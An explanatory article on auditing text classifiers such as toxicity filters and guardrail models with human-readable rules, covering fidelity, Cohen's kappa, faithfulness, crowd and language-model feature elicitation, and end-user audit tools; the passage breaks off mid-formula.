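# Auditing text classifiers with human-readable rules, and whether the rules match what the classifiers use

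## What it means to check a text classifier against readable rules

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, toxic or not toxic. Email services use classifiers to sort out junk mail, newspapers and social media platforms use them to screen comments, and schools use them to spot essays written by a language model. Companies that run chatbots use guardrail models, which are language models that label a request or reply as harmful or not. Most of these programs return a label or a number without a reason.

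One way to check a text classifier is to describe in plain language what it appears to do, then test how well the description holds. For example, "It flags comments that contain an insult" is a rule, which links a feature (a property that a text has or lacks) to a label. Anyone can read a rule, dispute it and try it on new comments, so rules appeal to people who must judge a classifier they did not build, such as moderators, regulators and users whose posts were removed. But a rule can reproduce the classifier's decisions without stating what produced them.

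### What goes in and what comes out

For most of the past decade, the standard tool for measuring toxicity has been Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw opened in 2017. It scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service.

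Someone has to choose the score above which a text counts as toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a test of how readily language models produce toxic text, used a threshold of 0.5. Other researchers have used 0.7, often without reporting it, so a comment that scores 0.6 can count as toxic in one study but not in another. Someone also has to decide what to do with a text once it is labeled. Facebook once used a continuous rule-violation score both to hide comments and to delete them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes a study of this system by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. They found that deletion, which came with a notice to the commenter, made people less likely to post similar comments again, while hiding had no significant effect.

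The model behind the score can change too. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without a changelog, and when researchers put the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts through a later version, about 10,000 of them moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues note that the service also scored only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit missing from its published documentation. An auditor therefore examines one version of Perspective, at one threshold, on one stretch of text, and rules that fitted Perspective last year may misdescribe it now. With guardrail models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whoever deploys the model supplies the policy in the prompt, so rewording the prompt effectively creates a new classifier.

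### The policy, the belief and the description

People who argue about moderation often mix up three kinds of rule: the policy the classifier should enforce, the rule users believe it follows, and the rule that best describes its decisions, which someone has to work out from its behaviour. An audit compares two of these at a time, and the meaning of a mismatch depends on which two.

Policies tend to leave more to judgment than they appear to. YouTube's *Vulgar language policy* restricts "excessive profanity" but allows vulgar language whose main purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic, provided it is not gratuitous. A classifier cannot directly look up whether a swear word is gratuitous. It typically learns from examples that people have labelled, so its behaviour can differ from the policy. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or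 unreasonable and is also likely to drive people out of the discussion. The instructions for the people who labelled the training comments required only one or the other, so Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective, learned a broader notion of toxicity than the published one. It also learned associations that no reading of the definition supports. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. When the policy differs from the description of the classifier's behaviour, the classifier is not enforcing its policy, and the auditor can then ask whether the cause is the labels, the training texts or the wording of the policy.

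Users' beliefs about moderation rules are a separate matter. Many people write "unalived" for "killed" because they assume that platforms bury posts with forbidden words, a habit described in BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). YouTube, Meta and TikTok all deny having lists of forbidden words, but their denials don't settle much, since TikTok admitted in 2023 that staff used a hidden "heating" button to make chosen videos go viral. The popularity of the belief doesn't settle much either. Researchers call such beliefs folk theories, and the reasoning behind them may be false or exaggerated, according to *Who Should Set the Standards* (2025).

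It does help to test a rule against the system's behaviour. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested the belief that TikTok throttles one side of political disputes. TikTok's system ranks videos rather than labelling texts, but the same logic applies. They followed 2,753 videos from 67 accounts and took 556,946 hourly readings. Pooling all the readings produced a gap in reach between the two sides, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The gap disappeared when they reduced each account to a single value, because hourly readings of the same video are not independent observations. The result rules out moderate or large suppression on the topics with enough data, but not a small effect. Where users' beliefs differ from the system's measured behaviour in this way, the users are wrong about the system, and some are censoring themselves unnecessarily.

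A gap between users' beliefs and the platform's policy is the hardest to interpret. The policy states only what the classifier should do, and the beliefs usually rest on scattered personal observations, such as a drop in a user's view counts, which Ibrahim and Girmay describe as a common form of "proof". The platform may have explained its policy badly, or users may have noticed something that the public policy leaves out. In 2019, for example, leaked documents showed that TikTok had told its human moderators to suppress content from users who were "ugly", poor or disabled. Telling these two cases apart requires a description of the actual decisions.

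### How well a rule agrees with a classifier

A set of rules meant to describe a classifier's decisions across many texts is a rule summary, or global surrogate. Its fidelity is the share of texts on which it gives the same label as the classifier. With f for the classifier, g for the rule summary and n texts x₁ to xₙ,

fidelity = (number of texts with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n.

Accuracy has the same form but compares the classifier's output with the correct label, or gold label, which people usually assign. The difference matters most where the classifier errs, because a good summary of the classifier has to reproduce its mistakes.

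In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted rules to small language models trained as classifiers, and reported the classifiers' accuracy separately from the rules' fidelity, which is how often the rules matched the classifiers. Their toxicity classifier matched the gold labels on 85.5% of test texts, and a rule with 16 features matched the classifier on 90.5%. A rule can match a classifier this often simply because both are mostly right. Fidelity was much lower on the classifiers' errors, which are what an auditor most wants to find. Across six tasks, the rules matched the classifiers on only 66.2% of the 281 misclassified texts, compared with an average of 88.8% over all texts.

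To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a classifier processes 100 comments and flags 30. The rule "contains an insult" matches 28 comments, and the classifier flags 24 of those.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Rule does not fire | 6 | 66 | 72 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The rule and the classifier agree on 90 of the 100 comments (24 that both flag and 66 that neither flags), so the rule's fidelity is 90%. The classifier flags 24 of the 28 comments that the rule flags, so the rule's precision is about 86%. The rule covers 24 of the 30 comments that the classifier flags, so its recall is 80%.

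These figures need something to stand against. The simplest yardstick is the majority baseline, the fidelity of always giving the classifier's most frequent label. Here that label is "not flagged", and the baseline is 70%. Cohen's kappa makes a finer correction, for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept its own rate of flagging:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. By chance both would flag 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.084 of the comments and both would pass 0.72 × 0.70 = 0.504, so pₑ is 0.588. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or about 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

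The 90% would have meant very little on its own. If the classifier had flagged only 10 of the 100 comments, a rule that never fires would also have scored 90%, with a kappa of zero. The baselines in the *J-Miner* tests were low, between 50.0% and 57.2% on the six two-label tasks, because the test sets were close to evenly split. Even a low baseline can help identify a weak rule. For the toxicity classifier, a rule built from 16 literal words reached 61.0%, only 3.8 points above the baseline of 57.2%.

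Flagged comments are usually much rarer on a live platform, and this can change the rule's scores even when the rule and the classifier stay the same. Suppose the classifier flags 200 of 10,000 comments, and the insult rule still fires on 80% of the flagged comments and 4 in 70 of the others. It then fires on 160 flagged comments and 560 unflagged ones. Fidelity rises to 94%, but a rule that never fires would score 98%. Precision falls to 22% and kappa to about 0.33.

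The small sample also makes the fidelity estimate uncertain. With 90 agreements in 100 comments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%, assuming the comments are independent. If a few people wrote most of them, the true uncertainty is probably larger, the same problem that invalidated the pooled TikTok analysis. No summary figure shows what the disagreements are, so the six comments that the classifier flagged although they contain no insult are worth reading individually. If all six resemble "I am a gay man", that pattern is the most important fact about the classifier, even though it appears in only 6% of the comments.

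### Whether the rule names what produced the decision

Even if a rule about insults agrees very closely with the classifier, the classifier may not be responding to insults. Insults often appear alongside swear words, so the rule "contains a swear word" might agree with the classifier just as well.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them take age and criminal history as inputs and do not explicitly use race, but both inputs are correlated with race in the data she examines. A rule that names race could therefore mimic the predictions fairly well even though the program never receives race as an input. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, which seems right for any rule that has only been shown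 to agree with a classifier's predictions.

A classifier relies on a feature if changing only that feature of the text changes the output. To test the insult rule, an auditor would remove the insult from a flagged comment and see whether the classifier still flags it, though removing the insult without changing anything else is harder than it sounds.

An explanation is faithful if it names what the classifier relies on and plausible if people find it convincing, so a plausible explanation may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. They also argue that a useful explanation may not be faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation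 marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, but the highlights would not show how the classifier works. A rule like "contains an insult" should be tested more rigorously because it is so plausible for a toxicity filter.

Fidelity can show that a rule summary is incomplete, but not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of fidelity as evidence of faithfulness to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Rudin's example is strong evidence against inferring the same reasoning from the same predictions, since the predictions nearly match although the inputs differ. The converse, that models that reason in the same way make the same predictions, seems sound. A rule summary that gives different labels from the classifier therefore cannot be a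 complete account of it, though it may still name one of several features the classifier relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation simpler than the model will be strictly faithful, and they call for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment.

In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often use "fidelity", "faithfulness" and "truthfulness" interchangeably. Their own "fidelity" covers how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. A published fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two things were compared.

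Rule summaries describe a classifier as a whole, while other explanations cover a single decision. The most common of these is attribution, which scores each word in a text for its contribution to the output. If "clown" gets the highest score in one flagged comment, the classifier may still not flag "clown" in a review of a circus. Conversely, the insult rule can be a fair summary of 100 decisions without helping the author of one of the six flagged comments that contain no insult. Someone appealing a removal needs an explanation of that one decision, while a regulator asking how a filter treats a group of users needs the summary.

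Checking a classifier against rules involves four tasks. First, someone obtains candidate rules from users, a language model or the classifier itself. An auditor then measures how often the rules agree with the classifier on texts that resemble real traffic, and compares the result with a baseline. Where agreement is good, the auditor tests whether the classifier relies on the features that the rules name. Reviewers can then use the rules to predict what the classifier will do with a new text or to find where it departs from its policy.

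## How features and rules are obtained from non-experts

People tend to give vague answers when asked directly what separates one kind of text from another. In *Flock* (Cheng and Bernstein, 2015), crowdworkers who had to say which jokes would be popular offered reasons such as "it makes me laugh". Researchers have therefore built elicitation procedures that give people narrower tasks, such as marking words in a message or explaining how two texts differ. They designed most of these procedures to build or correct a classifier, so they asked people what the right label depends on. An auditor has to adapt the procedures to find out what an existing classifier's label depends on.

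### Marking the words that matter

A mail filter that adapts to one user starts with very few labelled messages, and labelling more is tedious. In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011) let people mark informative words instead. They cite earlier work in which labelling a word took about a fifth as long as labelling a document.

The 43 participants, most of them students, had no background in computer science. Each read 24 newsgroup messages labeled by topic, six each on computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Participants had twelve minutes to highlight whatever they thought would help a program label future messages, and they could choose single words, phrases, punctuation or combinations such as "cold" with "flu".

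The program used these marks in a locally weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression learns one set of word weights from all the training messages and uses it to calculate the probability of each topic. The local version learns a new set for every message it has to label, and gives most influence to the training messages that resemble it. For a new message x, it chooses the word weights that maximise

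Σᵢ w(x, xᵢ) log P(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a training message, yᵢ is its topic, and w shrinks as the distance between x and xᵢ grows.

Normally the distance depends only on the words that two messages share. Wong and colleagues added a component based on the marks. For a training message on topic c, with M topics in all, it uses the score

s(c) = P(c) − N(c) / (M − 1).

P(c) is the sum of the values of the words in the new message that the user marked for topic c, and N(c) is the sum for words marked for other topics. A word has a higher value if it is frequent in the message and rare elsewhere. A higher s(c) shortens the distance between the new message and messages on topic c. Suppose a new message contains "orbit", marked for the space topic, with a value of 0.5, and "sale", marked for the sales topic, with a value of 0.3. Then s(c) is 0.5 − 0.3/3 = 0.4 for space, about 0.13 for sales and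 about −0.27 for each of the other two topics. Every space message moves closer to the new one, including those that don't contain "orbit".

The participants' marks improved the classifier on average, though some participants made it worse. Wong and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines precision and recall (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)), averaged over the topics. In their simulation, a computer picked the ten most informative words per topic from the whole collection. This raised F1 from 0.652 to 0.777, a larger gain than the participants' marks produced.

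The participants' words were quite different from the computer's. The most informative word for medicine was "writes", which no participant marked. It probably comes from the line that introduces a quoted message in a newsgroup reply. Participants preferred words related in meaning to the topic, and on average their choices carried less than half as much information about it as the computer's. Wong and colleagues suggest that software could propose related words for users to mark, but in their data relatedness explained only 4% of the variation in how informative a word was.

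This is a serious problem for an audit, because a classifier trained on these messages could rely on "writes" without any of the 43 people naming it. Qu, Arguello and Wang give a similar example from product reviews, where the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had none.

### Explaining the difference between two texts

In Cheng and Bernstein's system, Flock, crowdworkers compare two examples, because people who look at only one tend to notice its surface details. Each worker sees, for instance, an honest hotel review and a fake one without their labels, guesses which is which, and writes down a reason. Workers reasoned more deeply when they had to guess than in early trials, where they saw the labels and only had to explain them. Three workers judge each of 100 pairs, which yields 300 reasons for about $20.

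Software then sorts the reasons into 50 groups by their wording. Workers rewrite each group as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this person shifting their eyes a lot?", and others vote for the best version. Three more workers answer each chosen question for every example, and the majority answer becomes the value of that feature. A standard learning algorithm then assigns a weight to each feature. If the classifier still makes many mistakes on some examples, Flock can send those examples back to the crowd for another round.

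Cheng and Bernstein tried this on six tasks, four of them with text. Random guessing would be right half the time. The model with only machine features used features that need no programming, such as pairs of adjacent words. For the Wikipedia articles and the chosen answers, however, the model that combined crowd and machine features used machine features that Cheng and Bernstein had programmed themselves. Without the crowd's features, these gave accuracies of 77% and 62%.

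| Task | Crowd guesses directly | Model with crowd features | Model with machine features | Model with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or fake hotel review | 65% | 72% | 87% | 92% |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78% | 78% | 72% | 84% |
| Popular or unpopular joke | 58% | 63% | 56% | 65% |
| Answer that the asker chose as best | 60% | 65% | 57% | 71% |
| Painting by Monet or Sisley | 64% | 74% | 69% | 77% |
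| Truth or lie on video | 53% | 61% | – | – |

The model with crowd features beat the crowd's own guesses on five tasks and tied on the Wikipedia articles. People had the same evidence when they guessed, so they seem to have weighed it badly. Cheng and Bernstein checked this by asking ten workers per task to rank ten features by importance. The correlation between these rankings and the features' actual importance ranged from −0.18 to 0.16. Repetition was the best sign of a popular joke, but workers on average ranked it last. The number of workers who had proposed a feature did not reliably indicate its importance either. An auditor can therefore use people's suggestions as candidate features, but should calculate their importance from the classifier's decisions.

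The method can miss signals that readers don't put into words. On the hotel reviews, word pairs alone gave 87% accuracy, 15 points more than the crowd's features. The crowd's features are also expensive to apply. A simple program could extract only about a quarter of them. The rest, such as whether an article has a strong introduction, needed human judgment, which cost about $12 per feature for a few hundred examples. Language models can now do much of that judging.

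### Judging what a classifier has learned

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) starts from trained classifiers, which are small neural networks that turn a text into 30 numbers, called hidden features, and calculate the label from them. Each hidden feature responds to certain short phrases. Ten crowdworkers see these phrases as a word cloud, with the strongest in the largest type, and say which label the cloud fits, if any. If most of them choose a different label from the one the feature supports in the network, the researchers disable the feature.

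The network's output is softmax(Wf + b), where f holds the hidden features, W holds the weights that link them to the labels, and b holds a constant for each label. Softmax converts the results into probabilities. Disabling a feature sets its column of W to zero. The researchers then retrain the remaining weights in this final layer and leave the earlier layers unchanged.

Workers were fairly good at spotting useful features. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten features they rated highest made the classifier much worse, while disabling the ten they rated lowest improved it slightly. Another classifier, which separated Christian from atheist newsgroup messages, had learned to associate atheism with the names of frequent posters such as Keith and Schneider. Disabling about 14 of its 30 features based on the workers' judgments lowered F1 from 0.853 to 0.828 on messages from the same source,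 but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious web pages from elsewhere.

The workers' choices reduced gender bias in a classifier that predicted from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse, and that often misjudged female surgeons and male nurses. The gender gap in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the gap in false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. But in a classifier for abusive language, their choices increased gender bias. Many of its hidden features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and workers had left these features active. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender words, 18 of 30 on average. This reduced three of the four bias measures, but lowered F1 by 4% on one dataset and 1% on another.

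The workers were right that such phrases are abusive. But one hidden feature can respond to both the abuse and the mention of women, so "abusive phrases" would be a plausible but incomplete name for it. Larger networks are also harder to inspect. The researchers point out that BERT, a language model widely used for classification, has 768 features at the corresponding stage.

There is also some evidence against letting people choose features at all. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) found in experiments and simulations with a sentiment classifier that people's changes to its features did not improve it on average and could make it generalise worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues argue that their method avoids such pitfalls because people judge the features of the whole model, whereas earlier tools had them correct one prediction at a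 time. That may be true, but their method did not prevent the failure with abusive language.

### Labels, rules and prompts compared

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people without programming experience, mostly undergraduates at two American universities, to build personal comment filters in three ways. Participants imagined they were YouTube creators whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant first read 100 real comments on such videos and marked each one "keep" or "remove". These labels served as the correct answers for judging that participant's filters.

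The researchers selected the comments so that Perspective would rate nearly half of them toxic, but participants removed only about 35 on average. Participants also disagreed with one another. On half of the comments, at most 75% of participants took the majority view.

Each participant then used three systems in random order, for 15 minutes each:

- In the labelling system, they labelled more comments, and the software kept choosing those it was least sure about.
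- In the rule system, they listed phrases whose presence would remove a comment. They could require a match from a second list as well, or add an exception, and the software suggested similar phrases and caught spelling variants. One participant's rule removed comments that named a political party and also contained "kill", "dead" or "violence".
- In the prompting system, they described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they wished, and GPT-4 judged whether each comment fitted the description.

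The table gives the average differences between the finished filters in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules minus labels | +9.7* | −2.7 | +3.6 |
| Prompts minus labels | +7.4 | +20.5* | +14.1* |
| Prompts minus rules | −2.3 | +23.2* | +10.5* |

Prompts had the highest F1 because they caught many more of the unwanted comments. Their advantage is smaller than F1 suggests, because all three systems handled almost the same share of comments correctly. Each participant had about 35 unwanted comments, so a 23-point gain in recall means catching roughly eight more of them. If overall accuracy did not change, the prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Some participants would accept this and others would not. One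 said that a filter that is too specific is worse than one that is too broad, while another did not want to end up in an echo chamber.

Prompting was also the fastest method. Participants reached 95% of their best F1 within about five minutes, after reading fewer comments (53 on average, against 127 for rules and 133 for labels), but then made little progress. The recall of the rules kept rising for the full 15 minutes but was still well below that of the prompts at the end. Precision levelled off or fell with both prompts and rules, because participants kept adding new categories of unwanted comment and seldom narrowed existing ones, which many found harder.

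Participants who knew what they wanted found labelling frustrating, because they could not state it directly and sometimes could not find a relevant comment to label. One wanted to remove calls for violence but found none to label. Another worried that the software would learn an accidental pattern, such as the word "Texas" appearing in all the removed comments. With rules, participants could usually see why the filter had made a mistake but often could not fix it, since the same phrase might be hostile in one comment and harmless in another.

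When writing prompts, participants struggled to get GPT-4 to distinguish mild insults from serious ones, or threats from other uses of "shoot" and "kill". One filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and its author could not see why. Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, but GPT-4 still let it through. Many resorted to the other methods, either listing forbidden words in the prompt or filling it with examples.

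When participants ranked the systems for real use, no system ranked significantly higher than the others. Some preferred rules despite their lower recall because they knew exactly what went into the rules. The experiment used a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models would probably follow fine distinctions better, but even a perfect model could apply only the criteria that a person manages to express.

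### Why people's rules miss their own judgments

Participants in this experiment wrote rules for comments like those they had already judged, so the recall of the rules measures how much of their own behaviour they described. Their descriptions fell short partly because they had little time and a crude keyword system, but people with more time and better tools have similar difficulties.

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody can foresee every wording. One participant complained that to block 1,000 words, "I have to list all 1,000 words". Professionals have the same trouble. In *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*, six researchers and developers who write rules for extracting information from text told Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) that improving recall was by far the hardest part of the job. Rule writers can study the sentences that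 a rule matches wrongly, but they don't see the ones it misses. Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019), in *AnchorViz*, call a classifier's lack of a feature for some concept "feature blindness", and consider it unrealistic to expect people to list everything in advance. Showing people texts that their rules have missed is therefore likely to help more than asking them to think harder.

Exceptions to rules are also difficult to handle, especially with longer word lists. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues tried to remove personal attacks on organisations by combining a list of insults with a list of organisations. The rule did not work as intended because a comment can contain an insult and name an organisation without insulting that organisation. Some criteria, such as whether a comment is relevant to the video, also depend on information outside the text.

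Many people also cannot describe their criteria. One participant trusted an algorithm to find the pattern in their labels more than they trusted themselves to describe it, and the rankings in the *Flock* study suggest this was sensible. Written rules also don't update when people's preferences change.

A confident and specific reason for labeling a text may come from somewhere other than the text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) compares how students in Vermont and Wikipedia editors explain why a piece of writing looks AI-generated. Editors who tag a suspicious page can add a reason. Editors have listed the signs they notice on an essay page, and later editors take their wording from that list, so the reasons partly reflect what editors have learned to look for. If many people name the same feature, an auditor may be measuring how widely a list has circulated.

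Written rules and actual decisions also differ for whole communities. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, tested how well different models predict which comments moderators removed from 97 Reddit communities in 2016 and 2017. ChatGPT achieved an average F1 of 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when given the official rules. A BERT model trained on each community's past removals achieved 0.81.

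Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT already recognises the insults, hate speech and spam behind most removals, and that the more specific rules often do not show how moderators apply them. However, ChatGPT was asked in one prompt whether moderators would delete the comment and in the other whether the rules prohibited it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding the rules. The rules clearly helped in some communities, such as r/fantasyfootball, where they raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, though the trained model reached 0.82. That community bans threads about a user's own team, and phrases such as "should I use", which people are unlikely to guess from the rule alone, were strong signs of removal there.

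A classifier trained on past decisions can misrepresent them too. For each of 60 communities, Kim and colleagues trained a model that could score single phrases. Many of the models gave a high score to "mod", short for moderator. The researchers then generated 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of the 60 models flagged all 50.

The researchers took this as a sign that many communities tolerate little discussion of moderators, since in 16% of them moderators had removed over 90% of the comments in the data that contained the word. But half of the comments in that data had been removed, compared with about 5% on Reddit as a whole. If the kept comments are a fair sample, a removal rate of 90% in the data corresponds to about 32% on the site, which is six times the usual rate but still means that most such comments stayed up. The rule "remove any comment that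 mentions moderators" would therefore describe the 16 models much better than it describes the moderators whose decisions they were trained on.

### Asking about a classifier that already exists

To use these procedures in an audit, the auditor has to replace the correct label, or the person's own preference, with the classifier's output. Flock's comparison task is easy to adapt this way: workers would see one comment that the classifier flagged and one that it passed, guess which is which, and explain their guess. Flock pairs examples at random, but an auditor would do better to pair comments on the same topic, so that workers don't just describe the difference in topic. Some pairs should include the classifier's mistakes, because workers who see only sensible decisions will probably describe their own idea of toxicity. An algorithm could then fit the resulting features to the classifier's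 labels to produce a rule summary, and the auditor could measure its fidelity on new comments.

Marked words can serve the same purpose if people mark the words they think made the classifier flag a comment. Word clouds require access to the classifier's internals, but they already separate the words people think should count from the words that do count. People can also write rules about when to trust an existing classifier, as in experiments on "conditional delegation".

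Users often start investigating an algorithm on their own. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) examines cases such as complaints about how Twitter's software cropped photographs. In each, someone noticed a problem and drew attention to it, others proposed and tested explanations, and ideally the company then responded. These users know about harms that experts would not think to look for, but they can rarely check thousands of decisions.

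*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that helps non-experts audit a classifier. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the audited classifier was Perspective API. A user first labels a small number of comments. The tool compares these labels with those of the individual people who labelled Perspective's training data, and predicts how the user would label the rest. It then shows the topics on which the predictions and Perspective's scores differ most, and the user looks through the likely errors and writes a report.

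Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that expert audits had already identified, and some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective flagged too few veiled expressions of hate and too many uses of slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted. An auditor would want to turn patterns like these into rules. However, the tool needs each labeller's individual answers, which companies often do not publish. And when a user appears to disagree with Perspective, the tool may have mispredicted the user's opinion.

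More recent work on audits by non-experts also covers generative AI. Deng and colleagues (2025) developed WeAudit, a system that guides users through an audit and aims to produce findings that developers can act on. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a platform where community members share their conversations with language models and report what they were trying to do and whether it worked. These accounts could suggest what to test in a guardrail model. However, fidelity does not apply directly to a chatbot's replies, because they are not chosen from a fixed set of labels.

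IndieLabel's users audited a classifier, but their reports describe where it disagrees with them and do not yet state rules about what it does. To test the finding about reclaimed slurs, an auditor would have to collect comments that use the same slurs as insults and as terms of solidarity, and compare how often Perspective flags each kind. If it flags both equally often, "contains a slur" describes its behaviour better than "contains an insult".

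## When a language model proposes the features and people check them

Flock used paid crowdworkers to suggest features and then answer each feature's question about every text. Since about 2023, researchers have given both jobs to language models. Usually, a language model reads labelled texts and proposes features in plain words, a model scores every text on each feature, and a simple classifier combines the scores into a label. People then judge whether the features are clear. Researchers call such a system a concept bottleneck model because the final classifier receives only the scores on the named features, or "concepts".

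### Adding features where the classifier fails

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, built the Text Bottleneck Model (TBM), which starts with no features and adds them one at a time. If it already scores restaurant reviews on food quality and atmosphere, for example, a three-star review that praises both but complains about the short menu gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. The software puts reviews like these into a prompt, and a language model proposes a feature that separates them, such as "menu variety", along with a question, the permitted answers and a guide to choosing between them. The language model then answers the question for every review and quotes a supporting passage. Each answer counts as +1, −1 or 0, and a weighted sum of these scores gives the prediction.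 A new feature stays only if it improves predictions on a sample of 100 training texts by a set margin. The search stops after 30 rounds.

TBM roughly matched GPT-4 prompted with a few examples on 12 datasets, but did worse than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues checked the features by hand and found that some overlapped and some restated the label. The language model also scored features of fake news less accurately than features of sentiment.

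Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, object that in TBM the same model defines and scores the features, which leaves untested whether anyone else would understand the definitions the same way. Their method, LFD (LLM-assisted Feature Discovery), divides the work among three models from different companies. After a short opening phase that compares random groups of texts, the software picks two texts with opposite labels but moderately similar content. One model proposes features that could explain the difference. Some are patterns that a program can search for, such as a final game score, and others are reading instructions, such as "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative". The other two models then apply each definition separately, and the software discards the feature if their agreement, measured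 by kappa, is below 0.70. A feature that passes must also improve on the predictions made with the features already accepted.

The threshold limits how often the models can be wrong. If both mis-score the same share η of the texts, independently of each other, and half the texts have the feature, then

κ = (1 − 2η)².

A kappa of 0.70 therefore corresponds to an error rate of (1 − √0.70) / 2, or about 8%. For rarer or more common features, the same kappa corresponds to an even lower error rate. The calculation fails if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

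Wang, Xu and Yang compared LFD with TBM on ten tasks, each with two labels and 1,000 texts. The table gives balanced accuracy, with the number of features in brackets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two labels, and chance is 50%. The last column is for a classifier that uses a text embedding, which is a list of 3,072 unnamed numbers.

| Task | LFD | TBM | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
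| Loan applications | 77.5% (3) | 70.0% (6) | 79.0% |
| Science and technology news | 85.5% (26) | 83.5% (9) | 89.5% |
| Sports news | 88.5% (33) | 98.0% (2) | 98.0% |
| Sarcasm | 57.5% (15) | 70.5% (6) | 68.0% |
| Fake reviews | 60.0% (22) | 60.5% (9) | 86.0% |
| Mean of all ten (median number of features) | 70.8% (21.5) | 70.7% (6) | 78.2% |

On average, readable features lowered accuracy by about seven points. The loss was largest on fake reviews, where Flock's crowd had also missed much of what simple word pairs captured. LFD is also slower and more expensive than TBM. It takes three to ten hours and costs $5 to $15 per dataset, while TBM costs $1 to $2. LFD combines its features with LightGBM, which builds many decision trees, so a reader can understand each feature but can't easily see how the model combines them.

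### Revising a whole list at once

In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) revise a list of ten yes-or-no features, which they call a rubric. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the list and checks a text for all ten features in a single call, and logistic regression predicts the text's label from the answers. The software then gives Haiku a report of which labels the classifier confused, how often each feature gets a yes for each label, and how much accuracy falls without it. Haiku writes a new list that keeps the most useful features, and it replaces the old one only if accuracy rises in cross-validation. In a task about emotions, for example, "presence of exclamation marks" got a yes for several emotions, so Haiku replaced it with a feature about concrete threats, meant to identify anger.

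| Task | First list | List after 15 rounds | Haiku labels the text directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 labels) | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion (7 labels) | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 labels) | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

These are averages over three test sets of 100 cases, so the 2.3-point lead over direct labelling on emotions could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the first few successful revisions. Revision did not help on news topics, where the category names already make the task clear.

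### Collecting reasons from pairs

A model that has to list the features of a large collection in one go tends to miss some. In the method of Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, a language model compares two texts at a time and names the qualities on which they differ and the text that has more of each. Another call groups these remarks into shared features. A statistical model then estimates a score for every text on every feature. If Δ is the first text's score on feature k minus the second's, the model assumes that

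P(the comparison mentions feature k) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γₖ)

P(it favours the first text, given a mention) = σ(Δ + β),

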